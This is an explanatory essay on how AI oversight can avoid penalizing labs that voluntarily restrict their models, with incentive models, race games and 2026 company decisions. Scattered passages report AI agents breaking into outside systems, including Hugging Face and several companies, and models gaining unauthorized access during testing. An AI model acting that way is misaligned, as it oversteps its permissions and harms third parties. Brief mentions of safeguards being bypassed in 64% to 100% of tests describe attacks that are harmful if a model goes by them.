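# Designing AI oversight so that voluntary caution is not penalized

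## What it means for a rule to penalize caution

A voluntary restriction is a limit that a company places on its own AI development, release, sale or use when no law requires it. AI companies have adopted such limits since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back a text generator, and in 2026 the largest of them began to slow their training runs. Governments have started to oversee these companies, and a badly designed rule can leave a cautious company worse off than a rival that took no precautions. Regulators in environmental, aviation, securities and competition policy faced the same problem decades earlier.

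Suppose two laboratories, Lab R and Lab N, find in the same month that their newest models can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Lab R restricts its model by keeping it off the market, and publishes what it found. Lab N sells its model and keeps quiet. A year later, a legislature passes a law that gives each developer a quota in proportion to its past sales, lets plaintiffs use published safety findings as evidence, and sends inspectors first to companies known to hold dangerous models. Each provision sounds reasonable, but each falls harder on Lab R, which has few past sales, has published its finding, and is known to hold a dangerous model, than on Lab N, which has a year of revenue and no public record of the danger.

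In a loosely similar case, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and gave it to selected cyber defenders instead. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI could also build complete cyberattacks on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they were judging a competitor. The match is inexact because Zhipu released its model months after Anthropic's announcement and answers to a different government.

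### Forms of voluntary restriction

The oldest form of caution is withholding a model or releasing it in stages. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, then released increasingly large versions from May. Some researchers considered this a wise precaution, while others called it a publicity stunt, and people have argued over the motive for most restrictions since. Withholding can also be brief. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic released a public Mythos-class model with safeguards less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

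A company can also delay training. OpenAI described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) how it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off training its own next model that autumn.

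Limits on what customers may do are less visible and can be expensive. When OpenAI restricted the strongest cyber functions of its Astra model, it warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop tasks unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Stopping a long-running job partway through makes the product worse for the customer.

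Finally, a company can test more than the law requires and publish the results, including bad ones. OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, and said so the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists similar disclosures by Anthropic, which reported four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, and Google, which reported that its Gemini model had hacked three companies.

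Caution is harder to classify as voluntary when a government requests it. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* describes an arrangement, known mostly from what OpenAI's chief executive told staff, under which customers needed approval one by one. OpenAI agreed to it, but a company may agree to a government's request to avoid something worse, so its agreement is weak evidence of what it would have done on its own.

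### Developers, safety frameworks and oversight

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The California and New York safety laws set their threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) defends the general approach of writing statutes to cover large developers rather than particular models or uses.

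A safety framework is a published document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its core is a set of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. For instance, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer tightens security and restricts deployment. OpenAI's framework provides for a halt to further development at its "critical" level until safeguards meet a set standard, and Meta's rules out release at "high" risk. At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, listed six more companies, including Zhipu, that had promised a framework but not published one.

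Oversight of these companies takes several forms. Direct limits cap what a developer may build or sell, or set a standard its models must meet. Disclosure laws require developers to publish their frameworks or report incidents. Liability applies after a model has harmed people, who can then sue. Governments have general powers, such as export controls and purchasing decisions, that officials can apply to one company at their discretion. Companies can also join voluntary programs, in which they accept outside scrutiny in return for some advantage.

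### The incentive condition

Restricting costs Lab R an amount *c* in profit, through lost sales, customers who leave for Lab N, and computing power diverted to safety. For example, OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that it monitors.

Restricting also brings the lab benefits worth *b*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) describes recruits who chose the company because of some responsible practice, and says the firms they turned down then took an interest in it too. He sometimes saw a similar effect among customers and the media. Avoided accidents also count toward *b*. After OpenAI's agents broke into systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had to stop many research workloads and rebuild their security, with what it called "great cost and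 delays to frontier research".

Oversight then adds a burden, which includes compliance work, delay, fines, lawsuits and lost permits, each weighted by its probability. Call the burden *B_R* for a lab that restricts and *B_N* for one that does not. Measured from the profit it would earn by releasing with no oversight at all, a lab that restricts ends up at *b − c − B_R*, and a lab that does not ends up at *−B_N*. Restricting pays at least as well when

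*B_N − B_R ≥ c − b.*

A regime that meets this condition is called compensating because it makes up the profit a company loses by restricting. Economists would say it makes restraint incentive-compatible, meaning that the conduct the rule-maker wants is also the most profitable. A regime is neutral if it meets the easier condition *B_R ≤ B_N*, so that a company that restricts carries no heavier burden than one that does not.

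Let *c* = 100 and *b* = 30. The other figures in the table are likewise invented for illustration.

| Regime | *B_R* | *B_N* | Lab R ends at | Lab N ends at | Lab R's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalizing | 50 | 20 | −120 | −20 | 100 |
| Neutral, equal burdens | 20 | 20 | −90 | −20 | 70 |
| Neutral, lighter on restraint | 20 | 50 | −90 | −50 | 40 |
| Compensating, by a fine on Lab N | 20 | 90 | −90 | −90 | 0 |
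| Compensating, by a payment to Lab R | −50 | 20 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

Equal burdens leave the market gap of 70 in place, so a company that cares only about profit will release its model, just as it would with no oversight. Neutrality still matters, because some companies will accept a loss for the sake of caution. Suppose Lab R's founders will give up as much as 80. Under equal burdens, restricting costs them 70, so they restrict. Under the penalizing regime, it costs them 100, so they release. The extra cost of 30 gives the public no benefit and deters the only lab that was willing to restrict its model.

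A rule can penalize caution even when its wording treats both labs the same. Suppose a statute makes every developer of such a model pay 40 for an outside review. Lab R has announced its finding and pays 40. Lab N has said nothing, and if regulators have a one in four chance of finding out, its expected cost is only 10, so the statute penalizes caution by 30. An additional fine of 120 for concealment would restore neutrality, since a quarter of 160 is 40. Low odds of detection are realistic, since policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

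### Whether neutrality is enough

Neutrality is a weaker requirement than compensation and much easier to administer. A regulator has to compare two burdens to make a rule neutral, but to compensate for caution it also has to estimate *c* and *b*. Only the company knows these values well, and it has a strong incentive to misstate them.

The case for stopping at neutrality rests partly on the hope that *b* is large. If recruits, customers and the press reward caution strongly enough, *b* approaches *c*, and a government need only avoid weakening that reward. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and considers it very strong, though he mostly offers Anthropic's own experience of hiring as evidence. He does not rely on it alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators with employee-like access and, in the same passage, called on governments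 to require the same of its competitors.

A second argument for neutrality is that rewarding caution gives power to whoever judges what counts as caution. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* observes that a limit on computing power would apply equally to all frontier companies, whereas a rule that depends on an assessor's judgment of risk gives a hostile government a way to punish a company it dislikes. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) also warns that a regulator could retaliate against laboratories for political reasons.

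Advocates of paying labs for restraint argue that its benefits go to people who don't pay for it. Suppose holding back a release would cost Lab R 70 and spare the public expected losses of 200. Because the public doesn't pay the lab to hold back, the lab considers only its own loss and releases, even though any payment between 70 and 200 would leave both better off. Competition makes the problem worse. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma in which all the companies would gain if all were careful, but each gains more by cutting corners while the others hold back.

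A fine on Lab N and a payment to Lab R close the gap equally well, but they differ in who pays. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the firms that build on its model, and finds that audits and fines raise safety investment without public money but cut the profits from adopting AI, which may slow adoption. Subsidies raise both investment and profits, but the regulator has to fund them. A government can also offer legal protection instead of a payment. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would shield certified developers from liability when other people misuse their models, leaving victims to bear part of the financial loss.

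Much depends on whether Lab R's restraint really spares the public the 200. If Lab N sells an equally dangerous model in the same month, attackers can use that one instead, and Lab R's restraint prevents little harm. Restraint by one lab is most valuable when that lab is ahead, because it gives defenders time. Anthropic reports that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. A lead of some months made this possible, and a public benefit of this kind could justify payment.

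The opposing worry is that a program that rewards caution will pay for the wrong thing. A lab may postpone a model because its chips are late, and if the program pays it 70 for a delay that costs it only 5, the public has bought something it would have had anyway. Policy designers say such a payment lacks additionality. Caution can also be fake. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the promise in 2025, citing competition. Outside checks on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks are still scarce, so a regulator could easily pay for a written framework that the developer doesn't follow.

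Rewards for caution may also favor incumbents, because a company with several products can shelve one to earn the reward, while a startup with a single model cannot. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories asked the US government to support slower AI development. Critics accused them of regulatory capture and of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself (The AI Daily Brief, *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). Even sincere caution can backfire. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying release helps against misuse in the near term but probably does harm in the long term, because society then meets new capabilities in sudden jumps.

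These objections are strong against payment but weak against neutrality, because a lab that fakes caution gains nothing from being treated like every other lab. They do suggest that a payment should depend on something an outsider can check, such as proof that a model exists and that the lab did not sell it. A government can also reduce *c* without payment by holding Lab N to the same limit. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a model in which suitable standards for both the creators of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it can benefit everyone they bind, while weak standards for the specialists alone can backfire.

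### How oversight comes to penalize restraint

Few legislators would set out to make *B_R* larger than *B_N*. It happens by five main routes:

- A later limit can take past activity as its baseline, which gives the lab that held back a smaller allowance or a harder target.
- A law can hold companies to their own safety promises, which exposes the lab that promised most to the most violations.
- Regulators and rivals can use a lab's reports about its own failures against it, while a lab that reports nothing escapes attention.
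- Courts can treat a lab's tests and warnings as proof that it knew of a danger, and so make it easier to sue than a lab that never looked.
- Officials with wide discretion can act against a single company, as the US government did in 2026 when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models and the company, in the Cato Institute's account, blocked them for all users.

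## The commercial cost of holding back alone

In the incentive condition, the cost of restraint *c* was a single number, but it depends heavily on how close the nearest rival is. If Lab N is a year behind, Lab R can withhold a model for three months and lose about three months of sales. If Lab N is three weeks behind, customers can buy the same capability from Lab N within a month, and some will rebuild their software around Lab N's model and stay.

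A lab that keeps a new model from its own researchers also loses lead time, because labs use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the company's stock market filing as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that the company's revenue had grown about 47% over the previous quarter, to $17 billion. If a company growing at that rate fell six weeks behind its growth path and never caught up, its revenue at any later date would be about 16% lower than without the delay. This is close to a worst case, since a company with other products to sell keeps growing while it delays one model.

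### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a simple game. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its own *s* and otherwise ends in a disaster worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each loser. The "enmity" *e* measures how much teams mind losing to one another, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

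Suppose first that the teams know each other's capabilities and that Lab R leads Lab N by *Δ*. To overtake, Lab N has to cut its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. It can then expect about *s* − *Δ* from winning, against *s*(1 − *e*) from letting Lab R win. Lab N therefore stays back only if

*s ≤ Δ/e.*

The size of its lead limits how much safety the leader can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 1, Lab R can choose a safety level of at most 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If the labs minded losing only half as much (*e* = 0.5), it could choose 0.6.

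If Lab R chooses 0.8 anyway, on principle, Lab N wins with a safety level just under 0.5. Lab R loses the race and its rewards, but the chance of disaster drops from 70% to about 50% because Lab N no longer has to cut safety as much to win. That result depends on Lab N raising its safety level when competitive pressure eases. If Lab N is careless by habit and stays at 0.2 regardless, it wins because of Lab R's caution and the risk is 80%, whereas Lab R could have won at a safety level just under 0.5. In this model, then, lone restraint makes the world less safe only when the rival's carelessness does not come from competition.

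When no team knows any capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds *ε* of risk. The two effects balance at a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises, because each team is less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

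In a third case, each team knows only its own capability *x*, and chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1. The weaker a team knows itself to be, the more it gambles. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 2:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
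| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but the other patterns have exceptions. Adding teams lowers the risk when capability matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. At *µ* = 10 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which is less likely with five teams. When enmity and *µ* are both low, full information can be safer than private information.

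The result on information is awkward for oversight, which mostly works by making labs disclose things. But the result concerns what labs know about each other's capabilities, and a lab that could prove its precautions to its rivals would be disclosing different information. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement needs.

The model is an argument with no data behind it, and its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes the whole prize. In the AI market, even the second and third companies earn billions. The model also assumes that nobody is rewarded for care, so it leaves out the benefit *b*.

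### Rivals in the labs' own policies

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to commit the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its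 defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

This is the case where a rival is habitually careless. The argument depends on how competitors would respond if Anthropic slowed down, and Anthropic offers no evidence about that.

The rewrite split the policy into plans that Anthropic expects to carry out alone and stronger recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include a level of security meant to stop well-funded state attackers. GovAI, a research center on AI governance, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but did not lower any safeguard already in place. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently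 break them later.

Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, 2026, contains three promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it comes to believe that it has lost its lead.
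- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and delay until it does.
- If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first promise roughly puts *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e* into words, with caution lasting as long as the lead. Neither promise to delay in the first two lines applies when a competitor is close behind and careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, a point it spelled out in an April revision.

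"Highly capable" models are those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects of future models, though it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had reached it. Whether the first promise requires the company to delay therefore depends mostly on how far behind it judges its competitors to be, and outsiders cannot easily check that judgment.

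Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind wrote more vaguely that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

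Such clauses have a reasonable justification, since one company's safeguards prevent little misuse once a rival sells the same capability without any. OpenAI's last condition also keeps it from lowering its safeguards all the way to the careless rival's level. But one bad release can loosen requirements at several other labs, and each company decides for itself whether a rival's conduct has triggered the exception. All three companies have put in writing that their caution depends on what their competitors do, so a regulator could remove the stated reason for the exceptions by setting a limit that binds those competitors.

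### The restraint of autumn 2026

Several labs held back that autumn despite this pressure. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it probably lost only weeks of sales on the new generation. Google also withheld Gemini 4 Argon.

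Anthropic followed on November 30. It postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data) from November to January, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. It also began a trial of waiting 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones; Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Eadicicco (2026) described a third step, a pause in the general release of new advanced models, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

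Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others. The work they would have done on the next model is harder to recover than a delayed training run, which can start in January.

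The delay itself gives the rest of the world little extra time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues while the training run is on hold. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic maintained it while AI takes over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

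These numbers come from a simulation with wide uncertainty, and they measure only the delay in capabilities. Anthropic said it aimed to make its models harder to steal and better aligned, and six weeks of that work could be worth far more than three days. Nobody outside the company can tell yet, because the work has only begun.

Competitors keep working while a developer pauses. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A leader that made no progress for six weeks while open-weight developers kept their pace would lose almost half of a three-month lead, or about a fifth of a lead of six to seven months. Anthropic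 stopped only one training run, so it lost less. The gap also limits what withholding a model can achieve, because within about half a year anyone may be able to download a similar model and remove its safeguards.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all held something back within a few months, so a customer tired of waiting for one of them had fewer alternatives. This makes the episode a poor test of what restraint costs a lab that acts alone.

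### Whether caution pays

Amodei's "race to the top" is the main argument that competition can favor caution. It combines two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that recruits and customers reward a careful company, which makes *b* large. The second, which could be true even if the first were false, is that careful practices spread because competitors copy whatever wins recruits. This would lower *c* later by making Lab N behave more like Lab R.

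On the first claim, Amodei's own statements surprisingly weaken his side's case. In his November essay, he wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. He had given examples in October, in a reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). The choices he called "very costly to us commercially" included strict filters against biological misuse, the delay of Mythos, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a clash with the Pentagon. If they were that costly, caution did not pay for itself over the period he had in mind.

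Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, $17 billion against $1.4 billion. Restraint on the scale Anthropic practiced therefore does not have to ruin a company. The growth does not show that restraint helped, since the same year brought better models, which customers would have bought anyway, and nobody can observe the revenue of an Anthropic that released everything at once. Quarterly growth did slow from about 144% to 47%, but this does not show that restraint hurt, because a company that has just more than doubled its revenue in three months would probably slow down whatever its safety policy.

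The rise in Anthropic's share price is also ambiguous. Nolan reported that shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. Investors may have valued the company's caution, or they may have taken the delay as a sign that it had something unusually powerful. Rumors had circulated all weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, though the company had not confirmed this and some experts doubted it.

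The best evidence on the second claim is still Amodei's account of what happens after recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so the other companies may overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. A false impression can still spread a good practice, as he more or less concedes, but the practice may not last once a competitor finds that it can hire without it.

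Anthropic's September promise to admit outside evaluators is a more public example, since a White House accord later called for similar steps across the industry. The order of events is equally consistent with a race to the top and with a government that was worried about the same risks and would have reached the same idea without Anthropic.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic stays at the frontier to lead a race to the top on safety, but doing so also pushes everyone to build more powerful systems sooner. The trade might be worthwhile if the safety standard at the "top" were good enough, but he considers it "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits the tension. He also admits that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to insist on leading. They disagree mostly about how hard it is to make advanced AI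 safe, and figures on hiring or revenue cannot settle that.

A reputation for caution is also less secure than the argument requires. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before the delay, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Calvin's own complaints included $500 billion in computing deals and the rewritten scaling policy. The people who care most about caution are the most likely to reward it but also the hardest to satisfy, so *b* may shrink when a lab starts to compromise.

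Better evidence would have to hold product quality fixed. If customers paid more for the more careful of two equally capable models, that would show that caution has commercial value. Evidence that caution spreads between labs would be a competitor adopting an expensive safeguard after losing recruits because it lacked one, with no law or government request prompting the change. Both tests would be hard for outsiders to run, since labs keep their hiring data and most of their contracts private.

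The evidence on how much a lab will give up without compensation has changed quickly. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's past choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them. Forced choices are weak evidence of what a company will do voluntarily. At the end of October he concluded from the stock market filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks later Anthropic postponed a training run without waiting for others, though initially for only six weeks.

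## Common limits and agreements among competitors

When restraint puts a developer at a disadvantage because its rivals do not share it, the most direct remedy is to have the rivals adopt the same restraint. A legislature can set the same limit for every frontier developer, or the developers can agree on one themselves. Either would remove part of the cost *c*.

### What a shared limit changes

We can divide *c* into two parts, so that *c* = *p* + *d*. The first, *p*, is the loss of position, meaning the customers and research lead that pass to Lab N while Lab R holds back. The second, *d*, is revenue that nobody earns while the model stays off the market. In the earlier example, *c* was 100 and *b* was 30, so Lab R lost 70 by holding back alone. If *p* is 75 and *d* is 25, a law that makes Lab N hold back too reduces *p* to zero, but Lab R still loses *d* because customers cannot buy the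 model from anyone.

Most of *b* probably disappears as well, because recruits and customers who liked Lab R for being more careful than Lab N have less reason to prefer it once the law makes both equally careful. If avoided accidents are worth 5 and the rest of *b* disappears, Lab R loses 20 under the common limit instead of 70.

Lab N took 75 in business from Lab R while Lab R held back alone, but under the same law it loses 20 like everyone else. A company that profits from a rival's restraint therefore has the most reason to oppose a common limit, and a lab that restrains itself before a limit exists gives its rivals a reason to oppose one.

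Two labs that cared only about their own sales would both oppose the limit, since 20 is still a loss. They might want it if each also gained from the other's caution, for example because a disaster at one lab would turn customers and governments against both. Let that gain be 30 for each lab, and let it arise only when both hold back. Each cell gives Lab R's result first:

| | Lab N holds back | Lab N releases |
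|---|---|---|
| **Lab R holds back** | 10, 10 | −70, 75 |
| **Lab R releases** | 75, −70 | 0, 0 |

Each lab earns more by releasing, whatever the other does, but both would rather hold back together than release together. Wildeford described this prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied it to the industry's debate that July.

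The table also shows how much enforcement a common limit needs. A lab can gain 65 by cheating while its rival obeys, so the expected penalty has to be at least 65. If regulators catch one violator in four, the fine has to be at least 260. A shared limit reduces what a lab loses by obeying, but the gain from cheating is still almost as large as the gain from releasing was without a limit.

### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

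Amodei asked for a common limit in his essay of November 30, 2026, which sets out five elements for federal legislation:

- A developer would have to complete a risk assessment whenever it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and to make serious incidents public.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine frontier models. The government could block releases, training runs and internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined administrative process.
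- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones until a waiting period had passed. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
- Above certain capability thresholds, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

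The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Mowshowitz quotes with approval a passage describing it as "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. California may do so, as its attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill with its own "speed limits", according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

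The waiting period is the newest of the five ideas. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks models may soon be able to do this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. One day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest advance, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

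A waiting period suits a common limit well because almost everything a lab would lose by waiting is *p*. The lab could still sell the new model, so *d* would be small. It would lose research speed, but it would mind this much less if its rivals lost it too. Anthropic's behavior fits this account. Its voluntary trial lasts 14 days, 46 to 76 fewer than a common rule would require, and The Straits Times saw the difference as a sign of pressure from investors to keep pace. If that is right, a common rule would obtain the extra days of waiting that Anthropic is not currently willing to accept alone.

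The extra days would cause a moderate delay. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. In September, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" could do good, but this rule alone would not provide that much time.

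The rule has one clear advantage over a quota for labs that have already waited, because it applies to each new model regardless of the company's past output. Lab R's earlier caution would not reduce any later allowance. It would not earn Lab R any credit either, since a lab that waited 90 days on its last model would have to wait again on its next.

The difficult case is a lab partway through a voluntary wait when the law takes effect. Suppose Lab R has kept a model out of its research for 50 days, while Lab N has used a similar model from the start. If the law requires a 60-day wait and counts days already waited, Lab R has 10 days left and Lab N has 60. If the law counts only days after it takes effect, both labs wait 60 more days, and Lab R gets no credit for its first 50. A lab that saw such a law coming would then have a reason to use its model as much as possible beforehand. Counting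 the days already waited would remove that reason, provided the lab kept records that an outsider could check.

The words "significantly greater capabilities" could also lead the law to penalize caution by accident. If the law compared each model with the lab's previous one, a lab that made many small updates might never trigger the wait, while a lab that held back for a year and then made one large step would. Lifland's estimates assume every incremental improvement triggers the wait, an assumption he calls generous. Measuring the total gain since the last completed wait would treat the two labs alike.

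### The employee letter and the White House accord

Congress has not passed such a law, and the two best-known joint statements of 2026 impose no limit. Staff at several laboratories published the earlier one, a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into outside companies. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In June, Anthropic had published a report on AI that improves itself and urged its rivals to help build a multilateral regime, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

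Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that the letter asked for a brake to be prepared, not applied. The signatories made no promises about their own work or their employers' plans. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. It had 1,224 signatories when Mowshowitz wrote about it and 1,324 when the software developer Willison did. An early count, using headcounts from LinkedIn, put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

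The letter is good evidence that many insiders, some of them very senior, see the race as a problem their own company cannot solve. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". But the letter is poor evidence of what the companies would accept, because endorsing research into a brake requires them to give up almost nothing. xAI was also notably absent, and a brake that one frontier developer rejects has the problem shown in the table.

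Two months later, on September 29, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that problems get fixed. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

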